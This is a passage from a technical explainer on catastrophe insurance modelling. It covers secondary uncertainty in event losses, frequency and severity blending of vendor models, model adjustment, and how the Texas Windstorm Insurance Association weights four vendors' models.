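For an exposure of 100, a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 20, m and s are both 0.2. This gives k = 0.16/0.04 − 1 = 3, so a = 0.6 and b = 2.4.

The resulting distribution is heavily skewed. Its density is highest at zero, the median loss is about 13, and the loss falls below the mean of 20 about 62% of the time. The loss has a 10% chance of exceeding 50. A reinsurance layer covering losses from 50 to 100 would pay 1.4 on average, even though the mean loss is below 50.

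The formula fails if the standard deviation is too large. With an exposure of 100 and a mean loss of 20, the limit is 40, which would require an 80% chance of no loss and a 20% chance of a total loss. *Accounting for Secondary Uncertainty* (Varghese and Rau-Chaplin, 2013) replaces any standard deviation above the limit with a value just below it.

An error in the fit is easy to miss if an analyst checks only the average annual loss (AAL), because the mean can be right when the standard deviation is wrong. Homer and Li's formula for a uses the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, but the parameters in their worked simulation match the inverse of that ratio. For event 3, with a mean of 200, a standard deviation of 700 and an exposure of 4,000, they print a = 11.59, while their formula gives 0.028. The printed parameters still give a mean of 200, but a standard deviation of only 57.

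Gollini and Rougier (2015), in *Rapidly bounding the exceedance probabilities of high aggregate losses*, object to using the beta distribution. If a policy limit caps the loss, every outcome that would have exceeded the limit becomes a loss of exactly the limit. The loss distribution should therefore have a lump of probability at its maximum, which the beta lacks. They prefer to use a gamma distribution, which has no upper bound, and then apply the cap.

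The two distributions can give very different probabilities for losses near the maximum. In the example with a mean and standard deviation of 20, a gamma distribution capped at 100 gives a 0.67% chance of a total loss, while the beta distribution gives less than a 0.001% chance of a loss above 99. The objection is strong for a single building or a reinsurance layer, since both can be total losses. It matters much less for a national portfolio, because no storm will destroy every insured building in the country.

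### The loss curve with secondary uncertainty

The standard exceedance-probability (EP) curve in Touchstone, Verisk's modelling software, uses one mean loss for each simulated year. In Verisk's example of a 10,000-year simulation, the curve gives the probability of a loss above $75m as the share of years whose mean loss exceeds that amount. Touchstone applies policy terms to the full loss distribution before taking the mean, so the standard curve avoids the deductible error described above.

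The EP curve with secondary uncertainty adds up each year's own probability of exceeding the threshold:

Probability of a loss above x = (sum over all years of the probability that the year's loss exceeds x) / (number of years)

The insurer in the earlier worked example faces five possible events. In a 10,000-year simulation with at most one event a year, their rates correspond to 20 years with event A, 100 with event B, and so on. We now assume that each event's loss follows a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of half the mean, a spread that Gollini and Rougier use in one of their tests.

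| Event | Years | Mean loss ($m) | Chance above $75m | Years above $75m | Chance above $1,000m | Years above $1,000m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 950 | 100% | 20.0 | 39.3% | 7.9 |
| B | 100 | 500 | 99.7% | 99.7 | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| C | 180 | 250 | 96.6% | 173.9 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| D | 500 | 100 | 64.7% | 323.6 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| E | 1,200 | 30 | 1.0% | 12.4 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Total | | | | 629.6 | | 12.1 |

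With mean losses, 800 years have losses above $75m, a probability of 8.0%. Secondary uncertainty lowers this to 6.3%, because many of the years with event D have losses below their mean. With mean losses, no years have losses above $1,000m. With secondary uncertainty, about 12 do, which makes $1,000m a 1-in-825 loss.

Including secondary uncertainty can raise or lower a probable maximum loss (PML). In this example, the 1-in-100 loss falls from $500m to about $400m, while the 1-in-200 loss rises from $500m to about $580m. The large steps in a five-event curve exaggerate the changes and make the curves cross several times. For real portfolios, Verisk says the standard curve typically gives higher losses than the curve with secondary uncertainty at short return periods and lower losses at long ones.

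The curves must cross because the area under each equals the mean loss of the simulated years, which is $20m in both cases since the spread leaves every event's mean unchanged. If one curve is higher in the tail, it must be lower somewhere else. The curve that includes the spread tends to be lower at small losses because a skewed distribution puts most outcomes below the mean. At high thresholds, far more years have a mean below the threshold than above it, so the spread moves more years above the threshold than below it.

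A point on the new curve no longer corresponds to a single event. On the mean-loss curve, the 1-in-100 loss of $500m comes from event B. On the new curve, event A contributes about 65% of the probability of exceeding $1,000m and event B contributes 35%. A manager can therefore see how much each storm contributes to the 1-in-825 loss, but can't attribute that loss to one storm. Verisk recommends using both curves.

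Touchstone also lets users view each event's loss at a chosen percentile, such as the 5th, 90th or 95th. In the five-event example, the 90th percentile of each event's loss is 1.67 times its mean, so a curve built from those percentiles has an AAL of $33m instead of $20m. This curve shows a cautious scenario in which every event's loss is well above its mean, but it is easy to misread as a confidence limit that accounts for error in the model.

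### How much it changes the tail

There seem to be few published measurements of the effect on real portfolios. Gollini and Rougier used a table of 32,060 US hurricane events, in which the largest expected loss from a single event was $24.4m. They plotted the probability of annual losses up to $40m when each event's loss was fixed. When they gave each event's loss a standard deviation equal to half its mean, they needed a much wider range of losses to show the tail.

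Stephenson, Hunter and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a More Dynamical Paradigm for Natural Catastrophe Risk Modeling*, found a less obvious effect involving clusters of storms. In the winter of 2013–14, four European windstorms together cost insurers more than $3 billion. Some models represent such clustering by letting the number of times each event occurs vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, so that an event that has happened once is more likely to happen again.

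With fixed losses, an event that exceeds a high threshold once will exceed it every time it recurs. With secondary uncertainty, the model draws a new loss each time, and two extreme draws in a row are unlikely. Stephenson and colleagues show that losses above very high thresholds then no longer cluster, which conflicts with evidence they cite that intense windstorms cluster more than weaker ones. Adding secondary uncertainty can therefore make individual losses more extreme while removing the clusters of extreme losses that the modeller meant to include. They suggest linking the event rates to shared climate conditions instead.

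### How the implementations differ

A simulation that uses beta distributions must draw losses with the right correlation. Varghese and Rau-Chaplin use two random numbers for each event in a simulated year. One is common to all the reinsurance programmes that the event affects, and the other is specific to each programme. The algorithm converts both to normal variables, weights them by the correlated and independent standard deviations, and rescales the result. It then converts the rescaled value to a probability, reads the corresponding loss from the beta distribution, and applies the contract terms.

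Rau-Chaplin, Varghese and colleagues (2013), in *QuPARA*, call the single mean loss an oversimplification but note that working with full loss distributions takes far more computing. On a graphics processor, Varghese and Rau-Chaplin ran 800,000 simulated years, with 1,000 events in each, in 41 seconds, 24 times faster than their sequential version.

Oasis stores probabilities in bins, without assuming a beta or any other shape. There can be separate bins for no damage and total damage. This deals with Gollini and Rougier's objection and allows distributions with two peaks, for example if a building of unknown type is either very weak or very strong. The platform draws a random number, finds the corresponding damage ratio and multiplies it by the insured value, which adds some sampling error.

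Stephenson and colleagues describe a simpler alternative that splits each event into several rows with fixed losses and divides the event's rate among them. An event with a rate of 0.010 and two equally likely losses becomes two rows, each with one of the losses and a rate of 0.005. Ordinary software can then handle the spread without distribution formulas.

Verisk calculates distributions numerically. AIR Worldwide, its modelling business, has described using several shapes, including variants of the beta and a truncated gamma, and combining them across locations by convolution. Convolution works out the probability of every possible sum, as with the total of two dice. In its basic form, it assumes that losses are independent. For two copies of the $200,000 building above, it would give a 2% chance that both lose half their value, but the chance is 14% if their damage is fully correlated.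 In *Direct and Hierarchical Models for Aggregating Spatially Dependent Catastrophe Risks*, Wójcik, Liu and Guin (2019) developed faster ways for AIR to add up dependent losses using copulas, functions that link separate distributions into a joint one.

Verisk has since rebuilt its financial module. According to the brochure *Next Generation Models (NGM)* (2024), the new module accounts for correlations when adding up losses, uses separate distributions for sub-perils, and treats reinsurance on individual risks probabilistically. The brochure also lists a more complete view of tail risk as a benefit, but gives no figure for the change. Verisk released a preview covering seven models in 2021, and the new module became Touchstone's default in 2024, according to *Next Generation Models (NGM) Documentation*.

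The module changed again in the June 2025 release. Verisk's *Touchstone financial module improvements* explains that, for some policies that pay in steps as damage rises, the module now limits the contents payment using the distribution of contents losses and the building payment using the distribution of building losses. Other changes make the calculations more stable and make losses at each location add up correctly to the event totals.

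These differences can affect comparisons between vendors. A 2013 Lloyd's Market Association guide explains that RMS built its curve mathematically from all the events and their ranges of loss, so the curve could extend beyond a 1-in-1,000,000 loss. AIR's curve stopped at the largest of 10,000 simulated years. The guide advises putting very little confidence in that part of the RMS curve. If an insurer compared a curve with secondary uncertainty to one built from mean losses, the two would differ even if the vendors agreed about every storm and building.

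### What the curve leaves out

The curve with secondary uncertainty still leaves out uncertainty in the event rates. Halving event B's rate, as in the earlier example, lowers the five-event insurer's 1-in-100 loss on this curve from about $400m to about $320m.

The curve usually doesn't account for errors in the building data either. The reinsurer TransRe (2015) ran a Chinese property portfolio with different assumptions about construction type and number of storeys, and got a range of loss curves. It warned that such errors can matter at least as much as the uncertainty in the model. Gollini and Rougier argue that, since loss distributions inevitably involve judgement, computing time might be better used to test other assumptions than to calculate one curve very precisely. That seems right for an insurer that is mainly unsure about its rates or its data.

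Errors in the damage functions are harder to classify, because Dong and Wong include them in the correlated standard deviation. However, a simulation draws a new value from that spread for each event, so an error that is the same in every event averages out, as an error in a building's position would if a flood model redrew the position for every flood. Suppose the five-event insurer covers only wood-frame houses, and their losses before policy terms are really 38.7% higher than the model assumes, which is one standard deviation on Dong and Wong's figures. The insurer's true AAL is then $27.7m, but the simulation still gives $20m.

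## Ways of blending two or more models

An insurer that runs two vendors' models on the same buildings gets two EP curves, but it usually needs one to set its capital and buy reinsurance. The common solution is a weighted average of either the probabilities or the losses, and the two methods can give very different results.

### Averaging probabilities or losses

Frequency blending averages the models' probabilities at the same loss amount. Write Pᵢ(x) for the yearly probability in model i that losses exceed x, and wᵢ for the model weight, the share that model i's output receives. The weights add up to one, and the blended curve is:

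P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

Severity blending averages the models' losses at the same probability. With Lᵢ(p) for the loss that model i gives at yearly probability p:

L(p) = w₁L₁(p) + w₂L₂(p) + …

On a chart with loss along the bottom and probability up the side, frequency blending averages the curves vertically and severity blending averages them horizontally.

In *Catastrophe Model Blending: Practicalities*, Calder, Couper and Lo (2013) give an example from their 2012 paper on the subject. Model A's 1-in-100 loss is 200 and Model B's is 300, so an equal severity blend gives 250. For a loss of 200, Model A gives a probability of 1% and Model B gives 2%, so an equal frequency blend gives 1.5%. The two 1-in-100 losses are enough to calculate the severity blend's 1-in-100 loss, but calculating the frequency blend's requires more of both curves. Calder, Couper and Lo suggest that this difficulty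 with quick calculations may be the main drawback of frequency blending.

Both blends also have a geometric version, which multiplies the models' values instead of adding them:

P(x) = P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × …  and  L(p) = L₁(p)^w₁ × L₂(p)^w₂ × …

With two equally weighted models, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their values. In the example above, it gives √(1% × 2%) = 1.41% for the probability and √(200 × 300) = 245 for the loss. Guy Carpenter also mentions averaging return periods. The return periods of 100 and 50 years average to 75 years, equivalent to a probability of 1.33%.

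### One example, four "50-50" blends

Mao blends two models that each have seven events. The event probabilities are the same in both models, but Model A's losses are higher throughout. Mao adds the event probabilities without using the Poisson formula.

| Yearly probability | Model A | Model B | Severity blend | Frequency blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 3,504 | 4,252 | 4,986 |
| 0.2% | 4,986 | 3,494 | 4,240 | 4,875 |
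| 0.6% | 4,875 | 3,300 | 4,088 | 4,400 |
| 1% | 4,591 | 3,218 | 3,905 | 4,400 |
| 2% | 4,400 | 2,900 | 3,650 | 4,200 |
| 4% | 4,200 | 2,700 | 3,450 | 2,900 |
| 6% | 3,121 | 2,189 | 2,655 | 2,189 |

The severity column is the midpoint of the two models' losses in every row. For the frequency blend, Mao halves the probability of each of the 14 events, ranks them all by loss, and adds up the probabilities from the largest loss down. Model B has no event above 3,504, so above that loss the blend's probabilities are half of Model A's. The blend's 1% loss is therefore Model A's 2% loss, which is 4,400.

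The geometric versions give two more answers for the same pair of models and the same weights:

| Equal blend | 1-in-100 loss | Average annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, arithmetic | 4,400 | 199 |
| Severity, arithmetic | 3,905 | 199 |
| Severity, geometric | 3,844 | 195 |
| Frequency, geometric | 3,300 | 174 |

A "50-50 blend" therefore has no definite meaning until the analyst names the method. The geometric frequency blend is so low because it multiplies the models' probabilities, and Model B gives zero probability to any loss above 3,504. If any one model gives a loss zero probability, the blended probability is also zero. Calder, Couper and Lo say that "at least one version" of frequency blending can reach the higher model's losses in the tail. They must mean the arithmetic version. The rest of this section uses only arithmetic blends.

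The two arithmetic blends have the same AAL, the average of the two models' AALs (238 and 160), because the AAL is the area under the curve and averaging two curves vertically or horizontally gives the same area. An insurer that needs only the AAL, for example to set a rate, can average the two AALs and ignore the difference between the methods.

### When the frequency blend is higher

Dietz and Niehörster blended 15 hurricane models for Florida homes and found that the frequency blend gave lower losses than the severity blend at 1 in 200. In Mao's table, the frequency blend is higher at 1% and lower at 4%, so their result may not contradict the claim that a frequency blend reaches the higher model's tail.

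To see whether the frequency blend or the severity blend gives the larger loss at a chosen probability, start with the severity blend's loss, which is halfway between the two models' losses. The higher model's probability of exceeding that loss is above the chosen probability, and the lower model's is below it. If the higher model's probability is further from the chosen probability than the lower model's is, their average is above the chosen probability and the frequency blend gives the larger loss.

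In Mao's example, the loss halfway between the two models' 1% losses is 3,905. Model A gives a 4% probability of exceeding that loss and Model B gives zero, so a frequency blend with equal weights gives 2%, above the original 1%. At 4%, the halfway loss is 3,450. Model A still gives 4%, but Model B gives only 0.2%, so the frequency blend gives 2.1%, below the original 4%.

According to Dietz and Niehörster, when probability is plotted against loss, the frequency blend is higher if the more pessimistic model has the steeper curve over the relevant range. The rule reverses when loss is plotted against return period, which is the more common plot among insurers. In the Florida data, the pessimistic models' losses rose faster with return period at first, so the frequency blend was lower.

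In the far tail, the frequency blend tends to give the higher loss, because the lower model's probability can't fall below zero. With two equally weighted models, the frequency blend's 1-in-200 loss is always at least the higher model's 1-in-100 loss. With 15 equally weighted models, it is only guaranteed to be at least the highest model's 1-in-13 loss.

An outlier affects the two blends differently. Suppose 14 models give a 1-in-200 loss of $100m and a 0.4% chance of exceeding $110m. A fifteenth gives a 1-in-200 loss of $250m and a 1.5% chance of exceeding $110m. The severity blend's 1-in-200 loss is $110m. The frequency blend gives a 0.47% chance of exceeding $110m, so its 1-in-200 loss is slightly lower. If the outlier's 1-in-200 loss were $2.5bn, with the same 1.5% chance of exceeding $110m, the severity blend's 1-in-200 loss would rise to $260m and the frequency blend's would not change.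 The frequency blend's 1-in-200 loss depends on how likely the outlier makes a loss above $110m, not how large that loss is. The outlier dominates the frequency blend only at longer return periods. The blend's 1-in-3,000 loss is at least as high as the outlier's 1-in-200 loss.

One of Dietz and Niehörster's 15 models was a pessimistic outlier. Even without it, frequency blending gave a lower premium than severity blending, so the outlier wasn't the only cause of the difference.

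The choice of method sometimes matters very little. The Casualty Actuarial Society slides compare the two blends for a portfolio, using 400,000 simulated years for the frequency blend:

| Return period (years) | Model A ($m) | Model B ($m) | Severity blend ($m) | Frequency blend ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.6 | 253.6 | 173.6 | 191.5 |
| 1,000 | 46.5 | 70.3 | 58.4 | 55.8 |
| 250 | 24.1 | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
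| 100 | 12.5 | 7.8 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

At return periods from 50 to 250 years, the blends are within about 1% of each other, even though Model A's 1-in-50 loss is more than twice Model B's. The blends differ more at 10,000 years, but the frequency blend there is based on only 40 simulated years, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

### Blending by simulation

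An analyst can calculate a frequency blend directly from two curves, but most of its practical advantages come from blending the simulated years behind them. RMS's *Will it Blend?* (2013) describes the simplest version. For a 70/30 blend of two 10,000-year tables, the analyst draws 7,000 years at random from Model A and 3,000 from Model B, keeping every event in each chosen year. Ranking the combined years by loss gives the blended curve. Mao also describes a variant that chooses the model at random for each year, with the weights as probabilities. This adds a little noise, because the number of years from Model A then averages 7,000 with a standard deviation of about 46.

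Calder, Couper and Lo separate the choice of events from the calculation of losses. They first simulate a single list of years and events from the models' event loss tables. Then, for each portfolio, they look up each event's loss in the model it came from. All of the company's portfolios use the same list, so a storm that hits its homes in year 212 also hits its offices that year.

This preserves the dependence between portfolios, which averaging two finished curves does not. The insurer can add up losses across portfolios within each year, and calculate what its reinsurers would pay for each event and what premiums it would owe them to reinstate cover after a claim. RMS calls the averaged curve a "dead end" because it has no events behind it, so insurers cannot combine it with other portfolios or trace the losses to particular storms.

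Guy Carpenter describes another approach, which pools all the events and reduces their rates so that the total frequency stays correct. Mao's example uses this approach. Pooling gives similar results to drawing whole years when events are rare, but not when they are frequent. Suppose Model A has an average of three storms a year and Model B has one. If the analyst draws half the years from each model, 21% of years have no storm. If the analyst pools the events at half their rates, 14% of years have no storm, because a single year can contain storms from both models.

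Drawing whole years also has a limitation over longer periods. The procedure chooses a model independently for each year, which is fine for a one-year policy. But an analyst who joins 50 blended years together would lose the effect described earlier, in which doubt about which model is right makes both very low and very high 50-year losses more likely.

Weights that vary by region cause more problems. Suppose an insurer wants to give Model A a weight of 80% in Florida and 40% in Louisiana. It could take both states from Model A in 40% of years, both from Model B in 20%, and Florida from A and Louisiana from B in the other 40%. Suppose also that the two models produce identical results, with a 1% chance each year of a storm that costs $300m in each state and no other losses. The 1-in-100 loss should be $600m. But in the mixed years, the two states' losses come from separate simulations and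 almost never coincide. The chance of a $600m loss falls to 0.6%, so the blended 1-in-100 loss is only $300m. The AAL is still $6m, so checking it wouldn't reveal the mistake. Calder, Couper and Lo list using different blends within one correlated zone as a pitfall.

The Casualty Actuarial Society slides suggest a partial fix for a similar problem, in which two business units use different models. The analyst matches each event in one model to a similar event in the other, either by the rank of its loss in a region or by features such as landfall location and wind speed. When an event occurs in the simulation, the other unit's loss is taken from the matching event. In the slides' example, the correlation between home and commercial losses was 98% when both came from one model and 93% when they came from two models with matched events.

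With severity blending, an underwriter can use one set of weights for 1-in-10 losses and another for 1-in-200 losses. RMS says the simulation method doesn't allow this. Any method needs models that cover the same sources of loss, because an average of one model that includes storm surge and another that leaves it out is hard to interpret.

### What a blended curve estimates

Calder, Couper and Lo read frequency blending as simple Bayesian statistics:

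P(X) = P(X given Model A) × P(Model A) + P(X given Model B) × P(Model B)

Here X could be "losses exceed $500m next year", and each model's weight is the probability that the model is right. The result is the insurer's own probability of X, which accounts for its doubt about the models.

They see severity blending as a compromise. If two equally good models give 100 and 200, the true answer is probably between them. Any single number will almost certainly be wrong, but 150 won't be too far off.

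Severity blending is meant to estimate the 1-in-100 loss on the true curve, whereas frequency blending finds the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, given that the insurer doesn't know which curve is true. Suppose an insurer in Mao's example holds 3,905 in capital, the severity blend's 1-in-100 loss. Its chance of a larger loss is 4% if Model A is right and zero if Model B is right. With equal weights, that chance averages 2%, twice the insurer's target. An insurer that cares about its chance of ruin should use the frequency blend, in which the 1-in-100 loss is 4,400.

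The compromise argument also assumes that the true loss lies between the models' estimates and that overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful. Models that share a short historical record could easily both underestimate the loss. Holding too little capital can bankrupt an insurer, while holding too much only makes it less profitable.

Forecasters have studied the same choice as one between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. A quantile is the value at a given probability, so severity blending is quantile averaging. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that both methods give the same mean but that averaging quantiles always gives a lower variance. An example in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) combines two bell curves with equal weights, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25 and the other with mean 3 and standard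 deviation 0.5. Averaging the probabilities gives a curve with two peaks and a standard deviation of 1.08. Averaging the quantiles gives a single bell curve with mean 2 and a standard deviation of 0.375, which is narrower than the second forecast and doesn't reflect the disagreement between the two.

It is sometimes right to remove the disagreement between models. According to *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a paper on forecasting epidemics, averaging quantiles treats the differences between forecasts as sampling error, while averaging probabilities treats them as meaningful. By that reasoning, severity blending, which averages quantiles, suits two runs of one model with different random numbers, and frequency blending, which averages probabilities, suits models from two vendors who disagree about how often hurricanes strike.

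The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies of expert judgement. In 28 of them, a test at the 5% level would reject the quantile average as statistically inaccurate. Chance alone would produce two or three rejections. But *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites work in which quantile averaging did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes averaging at an angle between vertical and horizontal, which gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but a lower variance. None of this evidence covers 1-in-200 catastrophe losses, which are far harder to check against outcomes.

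Calder, Couper and Lo also compare the methods with a river crossing, adapted from an example they credit to Leonard Smith of the London School of Economics. In a version with invented depths, a walker who can't swim can wade through water up to 1.5 metres deep. Each of three models shows a channel 3 metres deep, but one places it near the left bank, one in the middle and one near the right bank. Everywhere else, the depth is 0.5 metres. The average depth is never more than 1.33 metres, so the averaged river looks safe, although the walker would drown in all three models. Testing the crossing in each model first and then averaging the results gives a 100% chance of drowning.

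The example slightly misrepresents severity blending, which averages losses of the same *rank*. If the three channels are equally wide, all the models have the same depths when ranked from deepest to shallowest, so a severity blend would keep the 3-metre channel. The warning applies more directly to an insurer that averages losses region by region, because models that place the worst storm in different regions can average out to a mild loss everywhere.

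### Adjusting one model or building a new one

Morphing means changing part of one model to resemble another. Guy Carpenter says that insurers typically do this when using both models would be too difficult. For example, if Model B has a more credible landfall rate for a region, the analyst scales the rates of Model A's events there so that their total matches Model B's. Severities are harder to adjust than frequencies because the analyst has to reshape a whole curve.

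The Casualty Actuarial Society slides give an example in which an insurer prefers Model A but thinks it exaggerates the effect of a warm Atlantic. The model has 1.76 landfalls a year in its long-term version and 2.20 in its near-term version, an increase of 25%, but the insurer believes the increase should be 13%. The analyst can move each event's rate 52% of the way (0.13/0.25) from its long-term to its near-term value. This is better than raising every long-term rate by 13%, because the increase differs by storm type and region. If the two versions have different events, the analyst can draw 48% of years from the long-term version and 52% from the near-term one, which is a frequency blend within one vendor's model.

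Crude adjustments can distort the tail. In another example from the slides, storm surge adds 18.5% to the AAL in Model A and 6% in Model B, and the insurer wants to combine Model A's wind losses with Model B's 6% for surge. Adding 6% to every event gives a 1-in-1,000 loss of $494m, while scaling down each event's own surge loss in Model A gives $475m. Both methods give the same AAL, but only the second reflects that surge adds proportionally less to the largest losses in Model A.

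RMS describes a more thorough form of morphing, which rescales Model A's event losses until its loss curve looks like Model B's. This keeps a usable set of events, and the weights can vary by return period. However, if Florida causes most of Model A's 1-in-250 loss and Texas causes most of Model B's, the adjusted losses by state will match neither model.

Fusion means combining components, such as one vendor's storms with another's vulnerability curves. Guy Carpenter compares it to building one's own model and says licensing restrictions usually rule it out, though an insurer can sometimes approximate it by using one model for homes and another for commercial buildings. Royse, Hilier and colleagues (2017) explore "plug and play" models with interchangeable parts in *The potential for the use of model fusion techniques*. Fusion also needs someone who can check that the parts work together,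 because good components don't always make a good model, as Verisk said of the 972 Florida models.

Imelda Powers, then Guy Carpenter's chief catastrophe modeller, said that adjusting one model is much more common than blending several (Evans, 2018, *Typically, re/insurers choose to ‘bend or blend’ their risk modelling needs*). Her firm had recommended using several models in most cases, so she had little reason to exaggerate the difference. As reasons, she cites the cost of licensing and validating each model and the difficulty of justifying the weights. Combining event sets is also hard, for example when one model covers hurricane damage on land and another covers offshore losses in the Gulf of Mexico.

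Regulation adds to the cost. In InsuranceERM, Dickie Whitaker of Oasis says the expense of getting several models approved under Solvency II, the EU's insurance rules, has discouraged firms from adopting more of them. Florida's insurance regulator did not allow blending in rate filings, according to the 2013 Casualty Actuarial Society slides. A cheaper option, one of four in RMS's *a weight on your mind* (2013), is to rely on one model and occasionally run a second, investigating when the results differ materially. This can expose a disagreement, but the loss curve won't reflect it unless the insurer then changes its model.

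## How model weights are chosen

Blending formulas take the model weights as given. An insurer can weight its models equally, favour those that fit past claims or hazard data, ask experts to set the weights, or rely on one model. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA) has tried several approaches and publishes enough information for outsiders to check how each one changes the loss estimates.

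TWIA covers wind and hail damage on the Texas coast for owners whom private insurers turn down. State law requires it to hold or arrange enough money to cover a PML that its board sets each year. The reinsurance broker Aon runs four vendors' models on TWIA's portfolio, and the board chooses the weights. These are the figures from TWIA's *Texas Windstorm Insurance Association 2025 Catastrophe Year Disclosure to the Commissioner* and from TWIA's *Texas Windstorm Insurance Association 2026 Catastrophe Year Disclosure to the Commissioner*:

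| Model | 1-in-100 loss for 2025 ($m) | 2025 weight | 1-in-50 loss for 2026 ($m) | 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | 7,176 | 0% | 4,653 | 20% |
| RMS | 6,193 | 25% | 3,864 | 30% |
| Impact Forecasting | 4,963 | 50% | 3,351 | 30% |
| Cotality (then CoreLogic) | 5,540 | 25% | 3,242 | 20% |
| Blend | 5,415 | | 3,744 | |
| Blend plus 15% for expenses | 6,227 | | 4,305 | |

The return period changed because Texas lawmakers lowered the funding standard in 2025. The extra 15% is for loss adjustment expenses, the cost of investigating and settling claims. All the figures are for a year's total losses.

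TWIA uses severity blending, which averages the models' losses at a fixed probability. Frequency blending would have given almost the same result for 2026. Interpolating between the points in TWIA's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* gives a yearly chance of a loss above $3,744m that ranges from 1.7% to 2.5% across the four models, with a weighted average very close to 2%. For TWIA, the weights matter much more than the blending method.

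### Equal weights

The main argument for equal weights is that insurers have little evidence about which model is best. Weights estimated from little evidence are mostly noise, and forecasters have often found that a simple average does as well as a more elaborate one. Equal weights also make it harder for anyone to favour the vendor with the most convenient result.

However, the result of equal weighting still depends on which models are included. TWIA gave equal weights to RMS and Verisk in 2021 and to all four models in 2022. On the 2026 results, the 2021 weights give a 1-in-50 loss of $4,259m before expenses, 13% higher than the $3,778m from the 2022 weights. If two vendors use nearly the same storm catalogue or damage curves, an equal average also counts what they share twice.

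TWIA averages four catastrophe models with equal weights when it reviews its prices. For commercial property in 2025, according to TWIA's *Commercial Property*, Verisk's model implied a 29% rate increase and Impact Forecasting's implied a 15% cut. The four-model average implied a 9% increase, while the insurance industry's actual losses implied a 1% increase. TWIA gives half the weight to the model average and half to those losses, which results in a 5% increase.

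### Validation against hazard data and claims

An insurer can test the parts of a model separately by comparing its storm rates with the hurricane record, its winds with measured gusts, and its damage curves with claims. Slides that Aon prepared for TWIA's actuarial committee show several such comparisons, with the vendors' names hidden. They are attached to a memo by TWIA's chief actuary (Murphy, 2025, *2026 Funding*).

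One of them concerns gusts of 170 mph anywhere in TWIA's territory. Aon estimates that two or three hurricanes produced such gusts between 1900 and 2024. The weights in the table below are proportional to the probability of two or three such storms in 125 years under each model. Bayes' rule gives these weights if the models start out equally credible.

| Model | Return period of a 170 mph gust (years) | Expected storms in 125 years | Chance of two or three | Implied weight |
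|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 2.4 | 47% | 37% |
| B | 134 | 0.9 | 22% | 18% |
| C | 61 | 2.0 | 46% | 36% |
| D | 20 | 6.3 | 12% | 9% |

Model D produces these gusts at more than twice the historical rate, but it still gets a weight of 9% after 125 years of data. The comparison is not quite fair to Model D, because Aon ran the models with near-term rates, which are meant to differ from the long-run average, and the gusts in old storms are estimates. Still, the calculation shows how evidence could lead to a weight, which most discussions of weighting don't show.

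Claims can provide a better test of damage curves. Hurricane Beryl led to nearly 32,000 claims in 2024, according to TWIA's *Meeting of Board of Directors* (2025). An insurer can sort such claims by building type, age and wind speed, and compare them with each model's predictions. However, a mistake in the estimated wind field would affect all of the claims, so they amount to far fewer than 32,000 independent observations. They also contain almost no information about how often a storm like Beryl occurs.

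Validation sometimes gives a reason to change a model before weighting it. TWIA requires stricter building standards and inspections than much of Texas, and Aon warned that the standard versions of the models may not reflect this. If all four models overstate the damage to TWIA's houses, no set of weights can correct the error. Aon suggested custom damage curves, checked against detailed claims data.

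### Weights from past accuracy

A simpler rule is to give more weight to the models that came closest to actual losses. A study in Aon's papers divides insurers' actual losses by the losses from three unnamed models. For US hurricanes from 2017 to 2022, the ratios were 1.4, 1.5 and 1.2, so all three models were too low and the third was the closest. The ranking is less clear when insurers are split by type. The third model's ratio was 0.9 for regional insurers, so it was slightly too high, but 1.7 for global insurers. Part of the gap between actual and modelled losses comes from costs that the models don't try to include, such as loss adjustment expenses.

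The record for a single insurer is thinner. TWIA's *Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2026) compares past losses, adjusted to current conditions, with two models' estimates for the same storms hitting today's portfolio:

| Hurricane | Adjusted actual loss ($m) | Verisk ($m) | RMS ($m) | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ike (2008) | 4,250 | 1,789 | 1,230 | Verisk |
| Harvey (2017) | 1,977 | 2,644 | 1,625 | RMS |
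| Rita (2005) | 334 | 746 | 531 | RMS |
| Laura (2020) | 25 | 39 | 57 | Verisk |

Each model is closer for two storms. An analyst could set weights in inverse proportion to squared logarithmic error, which treats an estimate of double the loss the same as an estimate of half the loss. Ike alone would then give Verisk 67% and RMS 33%, while Harvey alone would give Verisk 31% and RMS 69%.

The actual losses are also uncertain. Aon scaled up the industry's loss from each storm and applied TWIA's share at the time, but that share ranged from 3% to 56% across storms, and TWIA's portfolio has changed greatly. Moody's also used $6 billion of new claims to validate its 2025 update, and a good fit to storms a vendor has already used is weaker evidence than a good prediction.

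### What a few decades can test

A record of several decades can be quite informative about frequent losses. Suppose one model gives a 20% yearly chance of losses above $50m and another gives 40%. If losses exceed $50m in eight of the next 40 years, that result is 39 times as likely under the first model. If the two models started with equal weights, the first would then have more than 97% of the total weight.

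Now suppose the models disagree by the same factor about a much larger loss, one that is 1-in-200 in the first model and 1-in-100 in the second. Over 40 years, this loss most likely never happens. The first model gives that outcome an 82% chance and the second gives it 67%, so the first model's weight rises only from 50% to 55%. If the loss happens once, the first model's weight falls from 50% to 38%. The first model's weight would reach 95% only after about 585 years without the loss.

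An insurer that wants to weight models by their fit to past losses has good evidence for the average annual loss (AAL) and the lower part of the curve, but very little for the losses that determine its capital. Pooling data from other regions helps by adding more storms, but the insurer then has to assume that a model that works in Florida also works in Texas. The insurer may also have reason to use different weights at different return periods, because the model that best predicts a $50m loss may predict 1-in-200-year losses poorly, as these depend on rarer storms and stronger winds.

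### Cooke's method

If an insurer can't determine the model weights from claims, it can ask experts, but it then has to decide how much weight to give each expert. Roger Cooke, whose review of 49 expert studies provided evidence against averaging quantiles, developed a method that weights experts by their performance.

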